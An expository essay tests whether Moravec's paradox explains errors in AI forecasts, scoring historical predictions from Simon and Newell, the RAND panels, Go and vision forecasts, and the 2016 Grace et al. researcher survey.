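# Moravec's paradox and the errors in AI forecasts

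## What Moravec's paradox says and how it bears on forecasts

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as logic, were easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, were hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, though several other researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) made similar observations in the 1980s. People now also cite it to explain errors in forecasts, arguing that some AI achievements came sooner than expected and others later because forecasters had misjudged which tasks were hard. Researchers have been predicting dates for AI achievements since the 1950s, so this explanation can be checked against what happened. The comparison depends on which version of the paradox is used, because the people who stated it did not all make the same claim.

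### The statements of the 1980s

The best-known wording of the paradox comes from *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), a book about the future of robots. Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

Moravec had spent years watching computers do better at reasoning than at seeing and moving. The first AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems nearly as well as people did, almost on the first try. Around 1965, researchers began connecting cameras and mechanical arms to computers. Moravec recalled in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that these systems, with more powerful machines and larger programs, could sometimes, with luck, find a bright block on a dark table and grab it. The Stanford Cart, a robot with a camera,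 was controlled by a mainframe that computed for about fifteen minutes before each one-meter move. The cart needed about five hours to cross a large room. The gap remained in 1991. By then, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec judged that a machine to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would be complex and unreliable.

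The same essay has rough numbers. Moravec put the average computer of 1991 at a million times a person's power in arithmetic, about level with a person in chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. For the last figure he started from the retina. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as fast as the retina does, and scaled that up to ten trillion for a whole brain. The scaling rests on an assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, so these are guesses at orders of magnitude. (His reason for the gap was evolutionary: seeing and moving are hundreds of millions of years old, and abstract thought is recent.)

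Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could stack children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Among the difficulties that Minsky (1986) described in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, was keeping the robot from trying to reuse blocks that were already in the tower it was building. Everyday problems like this turned out to be more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. His explanation was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

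The block problem is one of planning and has little to do with eyesight or muscles. Minsky was contrasting expertise with common sense more than thinking with moving. In *Uncommon Sense* (1986), another section of the book, he argued that an expert needs a great deal of knowledge of only a few kinds, while a child building a house of blocks needs knowledge of many kinds (shape, color, time, support, balance) and a more complicated system to manage it.

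In *Intelligence Without Representation*, a paper from the later 1980s, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that language and reasoning must be easy compared with moving around and surviving, because evolution had taken hardly any time to produce them. He later remarked that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the paradox most briefly in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He also based a forecast about occupations on this lesson.

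### Newell's objection

Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, called an idea of this kind a myth five years before *Mind Children* came out. The remark is often repeated without its context. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) was describing a belief from the field's first decade, roughly 1955 to 1965, when researchers were dividing into two camps. One camp built systems that used continuous quantities, often networks modeled on nerve cells, and tried to get them to recognize letters, speech and pictures. The other wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and tried to get them to play games, prove theorems and solve puzzles. Each camp had picked the tasks that its own kind of system could most easily approach.

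The recognition tasks looked intellectually shallow to the symbol camp. Newell wrote that "a myth grew up" from that contrast that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and the functions people share with animals were very difficult. Recognition then seemed to be the foundation of intelligence, and problem-solving "an add-on".

Newell acknowledged a gap in what programs could do. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes that AI programs could play chess and checkers, prove theorems and do the analogy questions from IQ tests, but could not do the "presumably trivial tasks" called common sense. He rejected the ranking that people based on this gap, which treated recognition as the deep problem and reasoning as the shallow one.

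He offers no direct argument against the ranking, but two episodes in his history count against it. Theorem-proving programs were very popular in the late 1960s, but within a few years it was clear that they could handle only trivial tasks, and real mathematics seemed as far off as ever. Reasoning was therefore easy only on small problems. The second episode began in 1965 with Lawrence Roberts's work on recognizing three-dimensional blocks. To describe a scene, a program had to divide it into parts and use a model of what the scene could contain to infer what each part was. This called for symbolic methods, which makes it hard to separate seeing from reasoning.

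Newell, who had been on the problem-solving side, warned his readers that he was "a partisan" in some of this history. His remark is weak evidence about what is hard for machines. It is better evidence that the choice of tasks can shape the comparison. Narayanan (2026) has since made this criticism of the paradox as a whole in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

### Difficulty, order and forecasts

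People use the name "Moravec's paradox" for at least three claims, about difficulty, order and forecasts, and switch between them without noticing.

The difficulty claim is that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec made it in two forms, one about computation and one about people's guesses. He wrote in 1991 that reasoning is "in an absolute sense" much easier than perceiving and acting, meaning that it takes less computation. Later in the essay he wrote that getting a machine to see, hear or act reliably is far more difficult than "naive intuition" suggests. Minsky's warning that we "cannot trust our offhand judgments" about which of our abilities are simple is also about people's guesses. A forecaster who relies on offhand judgment will get dates wrong for this reason, though one who heeds the warning might not.

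The order claim is that AI acquires formal abilities, such as proving theorems, before perceptual and physical ones. As Narayanan puts it, scientific research would be automated before clothes folding. The difficulty claim implies this order only if we also assume that researchers put comparable effort, money and computing power into both kinds of problem, since even an easy problem stays unsolved if nobody works on it.

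Two of the people who made the difficulty claim, Moravec and Brooks, expected a different order, at least for robots. In a 1991 essay, Moravec predicted robots that could get around and handle most objects in 2000–2010, robots that learn in 2010–2020, robots that simulate their surroundings before acting in 2020–2030, and robots that reason in 2030–2040. He put reasoning last because it needed the organized picture of the world that the simulator would supply. He expected ordinary reasoning programs, with no robot attached, to keep improving in the meantime. Brooks similarly thought that language and reason would be fairly simple once a machine could move about and react.

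The forecast claim is that formal milestones arrive earlier than predicted, while perceptual and physical ones arrive later. People need this claim if they want to use the paradox to explain errors in AI forecasts, but it does not follow from the other two. A forecaster who believed Moravec and judged the size of the gap correctly would predict an early date for theorem proving and a late date for walking, and would be right about both. Walking would be as hard for machines as Moravec said, and the abilities would arrive in the order the paradox suggests, but there would be no error to explain. A pattern of errors therefore depends on what forecasters assumed as well as on what was hard for machines.

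A forecast also depends on how much harder the forecaster assumes the hard tasks are. Moravec was right about which tasks were harder but far too optimistic about when machines would master them. In 1984 he thought that high-level reasoning was "little more than a parlor trick" compared with perception, yet he expected "fair motor and perceptual competence in less than a decade" and machines equal to humans in about twenty years. He based these dates on the assumption that the computing power available to AI programs would grow a thousandfold every decade. By 1991 he was comparing the best robots to insects and had moved his forecast for a robot with most human abilities to 2030–2040.

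### How to measure a forecast error

Testing the forecast claim requires sorting tasks into domains. Formal tasks, such as proofs, programming puzzles and board games, have exact rules and checkable answers. Perceptual tasks involve making sense of images, sound or video. Physical tasks require a machine to move itself or handle objects in the real world. Language tasks involve understanding or producing ordinary speech and text. The paradox gives no clear guidance about language tasks, because Brooks put language with reasoning, among the easy things, while Pinker counted answering a question among the abilities of a four-year-old that are very hard to engineer.

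Tasks in each domain can also be closed or open. A closed task has fully specified rules and conditions, while an open task can present situations nobody listed in advance. Chess is closed, and some physical tasks are nearly closed too. Moravec pointed out in 1984 that a robot arm on an assembly line meets almost identical conditions every time, while a roaming robot keeps encountering things its programmers did not anticipate.

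A milestone is a stated task with a stated standard, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, whose first achievement can be dated. Its forecast date is the year by which a forecaster or group gave it a 50% chance of being reached. The forecast error is the year the milestone was reached minus the forecast date, so it is negative if the milestone came early and positive if it came late. A milestone is unmet if no machine has reached it yet. Once an unmet milestone's forecast date has passed, its error is at least the number of years since then.

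In this invented example, scored in 2026, three forecasters, Anna, Ben and Carla, gave dates for two formal and two physical milestones. Each cell under a name has the forecast date and then the error.

| Invented milestone | Year reached | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove every theorem in a set textbook (formal) | 2024 | 2030, −6 | 2024, 0 | 2020, +4 |
| Win a programming contest (formal) | 2024 | 2026, −2 | 2024, 0 | 2021, +3 |
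| Make a hotel bed (physical) | 2025 | 2024, +1 | 2025, 0 | 2040, −15 |
| Clear the table in an unfamiliar home (physical) | Unmet | 2022, at least +4 | 2032, not yet due | 2045, not yet due |

Anna, Ben and Carla lived through the same history, in which the formal milestones came first. Anna relied on intuition and expected clearing a table to be easier than proving theorems. Compared with her forecasts, the formal milestones came 4 years early on average and the physical ones at least 2.5 years late, which fits the forecast claim. Ben believed the paradox and judged the gap well, so he has no errors so far. Carla believed it too strongly, and her only physical milestone that can be scored came 15 years earlier than she forecast.

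The arithmetic behind this is short. Take the average error for physical milestones and subtract the average error for formal ones. The result is

(actual lag of physical behind formal) − (lag the forecaster expected).

For Anna, the actual lag is at least 1.5 years. She had expected the physical milestones to come 5 years before the formal ones, a lag of −5 years, so the actual lag exceeds the expected one by at least 6.5 years. Subtracting the two removes the effect of general optimism or pessimism about AI. If Anna had made every date ten years later, all her errors would have shifted by ten years and the difference between the domains would have stayed the same.

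Leaving out unmet milestones can make a forecaster's errors look too small. If Anna's table-clearing robot is excluded because it has no arrival date, her physical milestones look only one year late. Milestones with forecast dates still in the future bias the result the other way. Of those forecast for 2040, only the ones that came early have a measurable error today, so a recent set of forecasts will always seem too cautious. It is safer to count every milestone whose forecast date has passed, met or unmet, and to compare any early arrivals among later-dated milestones with the number still open.

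A single late milestone is weak evidence of a forecasting error, because the forecast date is the point by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see about half of all milestones arrive late. Similarly, twenty early milestones in mathematics do not count as twenty separate surprises if one new method produced them all.

The forecast claim would be confirmed if, within the same set of forecasts, most formal milestones came before their predicted dates and most perceptual and physical ones came after, and if the pattern recurred with other forecasters in other years. It would be refuted if forecasts in both domains erred in the same direction by similar amounts, or if the physical milestones were the early ones. If all the milestones came early and the formal ones came earliest, forecasters would have misjudged the gap between domains,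 but half of the claim would be false because the perceptual and physical milestones would not have come late. The late milestones might also turn out to be open tasks of every kind, including giving legal advice as well as tidying a kitchen. Forecasters would then have misjudged open tasks in general, and the contrast between reasoning and moving would explain little about their errors.

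## Early predictions about games, proofs, language and vision, 1957 to 2016

The usual story about AI forecasts rests on about a dozen often-quoted predictions. Most give a number of years, so we can calculate their errors, but few give a probability. Someone who says "within ten years" without hedging presumably thinks the event is more likely than not to happen sooner, so using the tenth year as the forecast date is generous to the forecaster.

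### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and business decisions. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, who much later objected to treating recognition as deep and reasoning as shallow. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon and Newell admitted that computers had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems, according to *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist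 blog post that quotes the talk at length.

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. If we count from the talk, the forecast date is 1967. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, puts the best programs of 1968 well below master level. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so the error is +30 years. Deep Blue never held the official title, but the prediction allowed for that with the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition", which AGIRecord includes in its entry.

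Some people who knew chess doubted the prediction from the start. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who recalled reading about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". The player was speaking long afterwards and got the year of the talk wrong, so this is only modest evidence of what chess players thought in 1957.

It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because its wording, reproduced in the online list *overly optimistic ai claims*, doesn't specify how important the theorem must be or how much of the work the computer must do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map, but people had devised the strategy, and the conjecture was more than a century old. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture,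 an algebra problem from the 1930s, but people had again supplied the statement. If the machine must also come up with the statement, and the result must matter to mathematicians in general, the date falls in the 2020s. The error is +9, +29 or more than +50 years, depending on the reading.

The other two predictions cannot be scored. Nobody specified which critics had to like the music, and the form of psychological theories depends on psychologists rather than on what machines can do.

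Moravec's paradox, used as a forecast, implies that AI should master formal tasks such as chess and theorem proving early. Both came later than Simon and Newell predicted, on any reading of their predictions, even though Moravec later described these abilities as easy for computers.

Chess took longer to master than the early researchers expected, and mastering it was less useful for the rest of AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled a widespread belief that the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles behind all intelligent behavior. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and its victory brought little progress on other problems.

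### Forecasts of machine intelligence in general

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. By his date, the forecast was for 1980, and the error is at least +46 years because machines still can't do all the work a person can.

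After this line, Simon discussed which jobs people would keep. He thought their greatest advantage would lie in work that needs "flexible manipulation" of surroundings that are "relatively rough". His examples were some manual work and the operation of earth-moving equipment, along with some unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services. He had already seen that open physical tasks would be the hardest to hand over to machines, though he thought machines would be technically capable of them by 1980. People often cite the line as the mistake that Moravec's paradox explains, on the view that Simon had seen programs do hard things and assumed the easy things would follow, but the passage does not fit that reading well.

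A forecast about "any work" cannot go into one domain, because the milestone arrives only when the last kind of work does:

date for all work = latest of the dates for formal, perceptual, physical and language work.

If a forecaster had been exactly right about the first three domains to be solved but forty years too early about the last, the general forecast would also be forty years too early, and we could not tell from it which domain caused the error.

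Marvin Minsky's general forecasts have the same problem and are vaguer. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", but he named no test or exact year. A 1970 article in *Life* attributed a more specific forecast to him, that in three to eight years a machine would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors elsewhere in the article to doubt the reporting, so it is better left out of the count.

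Other researchers of the period had a fair idea of what would be hard. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that the main problem might be to build a machine with the intelligence "of a small lizard, totally unable to play draughts" (checkers). After that, he thought, building a machine equal to a human baby would mostly take more money, and one equal to a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. This closely resembles Moravec's later argument from evolution. Good still guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines in an explosive burst of progress.

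Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he listed pattern recognition, judgment and insight among the things computers found unusually difficult, and suspected that these would need a new type of computer. Two years later he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programs, which search for solutions using rules of thumb. He called the next step in machine translation formidable and did not expect much from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two. Shannon seldom gave a date for a specific ability, so few of his predictions can be scored, but he expected progress in the order that the paradox suggests. People had noticed the gap well before the 1980s, but noticing it did not determine the dates they predicted.

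The first known survey of researchers was also about general intelligence. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked some sixty computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The median respondent expected it between 1992 and 2022. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. John McCarthy, another founder, said in 1978 that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away.

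### The expert panels of 1964 and 1973

To compare domains, we need forecasts of specific abilities by the same people at about the same time. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, collected some in 1963 and 1964. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. The method was meant to keep forceful or famous members from swaying the group. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, each went through four rounds.

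For each event, Gordon and Helmer found the year by which each respondent gave it a 50% chance, then took the median of those years. This is the forecast date as defined earlier, so it requires no guess about the forecaster's confidence. They listed the events in order of their medians but discussed only some of the dates in the text. The ranges in the table below come from that order, because a median must lie between the known dates on either side of it. The outcome dates are judgments, because most of the events lack an exact standard.

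| Item in the 1964 study | Domain | Forecast date | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | Language | 1971–1975 | Rough translation of Russian for the US Air Force from 1970 | −5 to −1 |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | Language | 1974–1979 | About 2016, with neural networks | About +37 to +42 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Mixed | 1979–1990 | 1972 for abdominal pain; 2020s for symptoms in general | −18 to −7, or at least +30 |
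| Widespread robot services for refuse, housework and sewers | Physical | 1979–1990 | Unmet, apart from single-purpose machines such as robot vacuums | At least +36 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Mixed | 1990 | Mid-2020s | About +35 |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | Physical | 1990–2010 | Highways unmet; driverless taxis from 2020 | At least +16 for highways; +10 to +30 for taxis |

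Whether the predictions in the translation rows came true depends on the standard used. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective written for RAND, Bauman (2020) counted automated translators among the predictions that came true. But a translator that reliably got the grammar right took about four decades longer than the panel expected. In 1966, two years after the study, an advisory committee told the US government that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and funding stopped.

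Medical diagnosis shows a similar pattern. A program in Leeds could diagnose acute abdominal pain in 1972 because its developers had restricted it to a short list of possible causes and a standard set of questions, which made the task nearly closed. Diagnosing patients who could have any complaint is an open task, and programs took some fifty years longer to handle it. The early and late results were in the same domain and differed in how open the task was.

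The IQ item began as a question about when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel's answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. When they explained that "comprehends" meant only responding to printed questions, which might include diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. The panel agreed more closely on the clearer question, but its forecast was still inaccurate. Machines that could do this with both text and diagrams arrived with large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and, in this case, images.

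Bad luck is unlikely to explain a miss of this size. The panels on science, automation and space also gave years by which they were 90% confident a development would happen, and these were typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% years. At that ratio, a 50% chance by 1990 implies 90% confidence by about 2011, and the machines came more than a decade after that.

The panel expected robot servants no later than the IQ machine, and possibly eleven years earlier, but the IQ machine came first. If the error is +35 years for the IQ machine and at least +36 for the robots, the robot forecast is so far worse by at least one year, and by as much as twelve if its date was 1979. The panel did misjudge the gap in the direction the paradox suggests, but both forecasts were more than thirty years too early. Moravec counted intelligence tests among the tasks that were comparatively easy for computers,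 so the IQ machine's lateness does not fit the forecast claim.

Even the small difference between the predictions for the IQ machine and the robots is doubtful, because the machine only had to be available, while the robots had to be in widespread use, which also depends on price and demand. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for a gradual development. The study is also less useful here because the automation panel's list contained no board games or proofs.

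In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked a second panel of AI experts to give two dates for each item on a list of hypothetical products of AI research, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. The prototype date is closer to what a milestone measures. The commercial date also includes the time the experts expected a product to take to get from the laboratory to a customer, a delay that can make physical tasks seem to have been achieved later than they were. The researchers were also more guarded than the founders had been, and described machines as still far from intelligence comparable to human thought.

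### Go and the photograph of a bird

Some famous forecasts made after Deep Blue's victory erred in the other direction. In July 1997 the *New York Times* wrote about Go, an Asian board game in which players surround territory with stones. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who was fond of the game, told the paper, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. The reporter recalled the remark in a 2016 article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

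Hut had reasons for his prediction, since a Go player has far more possible moves each turn than a chess player and it is hard to tell from a position who is winning. The exhaustive search that worked for Deep Blue was therefore of little use in Go, and Go programmers thought that a program would have to recognize patterns on the board as people do. Programs improved anyway. In March 2013 a program called Crazy Stone, given a head start of four stones, beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, according to the blog post *Notch one more for computers*. By 2014 machines matched or surpassed the best people at checkers, chess, Othello, Scrabble and backgammon, according to a WIRED article quoted in the discussion thread *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless*. Go was the conspicuous exception, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that year that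 it would take perhaps another ten years, which was a common estimate.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. That was 81 years earlier than Hut's hundred-year estimate and eight years earlier than the estimate made in 2014.

Go is as formal and closed as chess, so these early arrivals seem to support the forecast claim, but the way AlphaGo worked complicates this. It combined search with neural networks of a type that engineers had developed for recognizing images, and these networks processed the stones on the board much as others processed the pixels of a photograph. One of the most surprising milestones in reasoning thus came early because of progress in perception.

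The xkcd web comic *Tasks* (September 24, 2014) contains a famous pessimistic forecast about computer vision. A man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park, and she says she needs a few hours. When he adds that it should check whether the photo is of a bird, she says she needs "a research team and five years". The comic's hover text describes an earlier mistake in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, Minsky supposedly gave some undergraduates the summer to get a computer with a camera to identify objects in a scene.

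That project took place at MIT in 1966. Its goal was arguably reached in 2012, when a neural network sharply cut the error rate in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The forecast error is about +46 years, if we treat a summer assignment as a considered forecast.

The programmer's five-year estimate ran to 2019. In October 2014, within weeks of the comic's publication, the photo-sharing site Flickr put up a page that did both of its tasks, so the error is −5. The thousand categories in the 2012 contest had already included dozens of kinds of birds, so most of the mistake was about what existing software could do rather than about the future. The programmer was also estimating how long a team starting from nothing would need, not when someone would first succeed. In *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, Willison (2024) noted that the bird problem had gone from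 "PhD-level to trivially easy", but he thought the comic's broader point, that it is hard to tell easy tasks from nearly impossible ones, still held.

### How to read famous predictions

The forecasts of games and vision fall into two groups by date.

| Forecast | Domain | Forecast date | Reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (1957) | Formal | 1967 | 1997 | +30 |
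| Identify objects in a scene (1966) | Perceptual | 1966 | About 2012 | About +46 |
| Beat people at Go (1997) | Formal | About 2097 | 2016 | About −81 |
| Beat people at Go (2014) | Formal | 2024 | 2016 | −8 |
| Recognize a bird in a photo (2014) | Perceptual | 2019 | 2014 | −5 |

Both achievements forecast in the 1950s and 1960s came later than predicted, and all three forecast from 1997 onward came earlier. Each group includes formal and perceptual tasks. Anyone who cites only the summer vision project and AlphaGo will conclude that perception comes later than predicted and games come earlier, but the chess prediction and the bird comic support the opposite conclusion equally well.

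A milestone that is still ahead when someone makes a forecast can arrive early by at most the length of the forecast. The milestones in Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions could arrive no more than ten years early, but there was no limit to how late they could be. The milestone in Hut's hundred-year forecast could arrive almost a century early and could not be late before 2097. This helps explain why bold short forecasts tend to become famous because their milestones came late, and cautious long ones because their milestones came early.

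People also remember forecasts because they failed, so the famous ones are not a fair sample. Larger collections of AI predictions do not fully solve this problem. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a related collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. He suspected that people with different social circles would have collected different forecasts. The forecasts in both collections were for AI as a whole, so they cannot be divided by domain.

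The people who make public predictions are not typical either. The forecasting project AI Impacts compared Michie's 1972 survey with six early public statements in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, and found that the surveyed researchers seemed more pessimistic. A companion post, *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that public statements tend to be more optimistic in general. Simon and Minsky were leaders of a new field and had reasons to promote it. Hut was an enthusiast for the game he was defending. Coulom, who built Go programs, made a much more accurate prediction, but he also had seventeen more years of progress to go on.

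These famous predictions refute the simple claim that experts underestimated how well machines would reason and overestimated how well they would see. They cannot show whether a typical researcher misjudged one domain more than another, because the year, the forecaster and the task all change from one prediction to the next. Asking the same people about many tasks at once allows a fairer comparison, and a large survey of AI researchers did this in 2016.

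## What AI researchers forecast in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, picked at random, so each task received forecasts from between 24 and 52 people.

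The respondents knew machine learning but not necessarily robotics. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might not represent AI as a whole, and suggested that later surveys include roboticists. The respondents also disagreed a great deal. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

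### Feasibility and framing

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would. This definition suits a test of Moravec's paradox because it partly removes differences in how much effort labs put into each kind of task, but it makes the forecasts hard to score. If no machine has beaten the best people at the video game Angry Birds, the game may be hard for machines, or it may be that no well-resourced lab has tried.

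Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers often didn't match. For writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, the median answer to the first version was a 50% chance within 7 years. The median answers to the second were a 25% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which lists the answers to both versions, describes the second as consistently producing later forecasts. Levermore (2023), who graded the forecasts, checked ten tasks and found the effect in only five.

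Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts for AI in general. Respondents expected that in 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who were asked about every occupation, after questions about particular jobs, answered 122 years.

To get a single date for each task, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, which gave a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves from both versions of the question:

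F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i assigns to the task being feasible within t years. The forecast date is the year when the average across respondents, F(t), reaches 50%.

The dates depend on how the forecasts are averaged. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. They took the median of the numbers that define each curve's shape. Apparently because of this difference in method, they put the 2016 respondents' date for an AI-written bestseller at 2059, while Grace and colleagues had put it at 2049. The 2019 respondents expected the bestseller by 2034.

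The table lists 13 of the 32 tasks. The second and third columns show the median answers to the two versions of the question, and the last column shows the combined forecast from the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Task (2016 survey) | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | 3.0 years (2019) |
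| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 years (2020) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 years (2022) |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 10 | 65% | 7.8 years (2024) |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | 8.0 years (2024) |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list | 10 | 50% | 8.2 years (2024) |
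| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 10 | 57.5% | 8.4 years (2024) |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | 9.6 years (2026) |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 10 | 30% | 11.8 years (2028) |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 years (2034) |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% | 33.0 years (2049) |
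| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 35 | 5% | 33.8 years (2050) |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 50 | 5% | 43.4 years (2059) |

The combined forecasts are better to use as forecast dates because they include everyone who answered. Both people who graded the survey in 2023 used the second column instead.

### Levermore's score

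In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, with an uncertainty range of seven to fifteen. The respondents' probabilities implied that it would have met about nine.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore used the probability respondents gave that each task would be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey, and allowed another year for a lab to do it. Where 5.5 years fell between two of their answers, he used the lower probability. For example, respondents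 gave a 10% chance that AI could write Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he used 10%. He judged that AI could write such code, so this forecast added (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total before averaging.

The respondents' forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the respondents were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic overall.

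The score is weaker evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, and so expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, would have scored about 0.22. The respondents' ordering contained some information, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gives an average score of about 0.27. But about 70% of their total squared error came from six milestones that Levermore counted as 10% forecasts and judged to have been met. These were writing Python code, transcribing speech, making a video of a scene from a new angle, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Levermore's rounding exaggerates these misses, because the respondents' actual probabilities at 5.5 years were somewhat higher than 10%. His impression was that text generation and coding had progressed faster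 than the respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

### Alexander's count

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He counted six as too early and six as too late, although the dates in his table seem to make seven too late. He found the accuracy "mind-boggling" and was especially struck that the respondents had forecast the school essay for 2023, the year he thought AI managed it.

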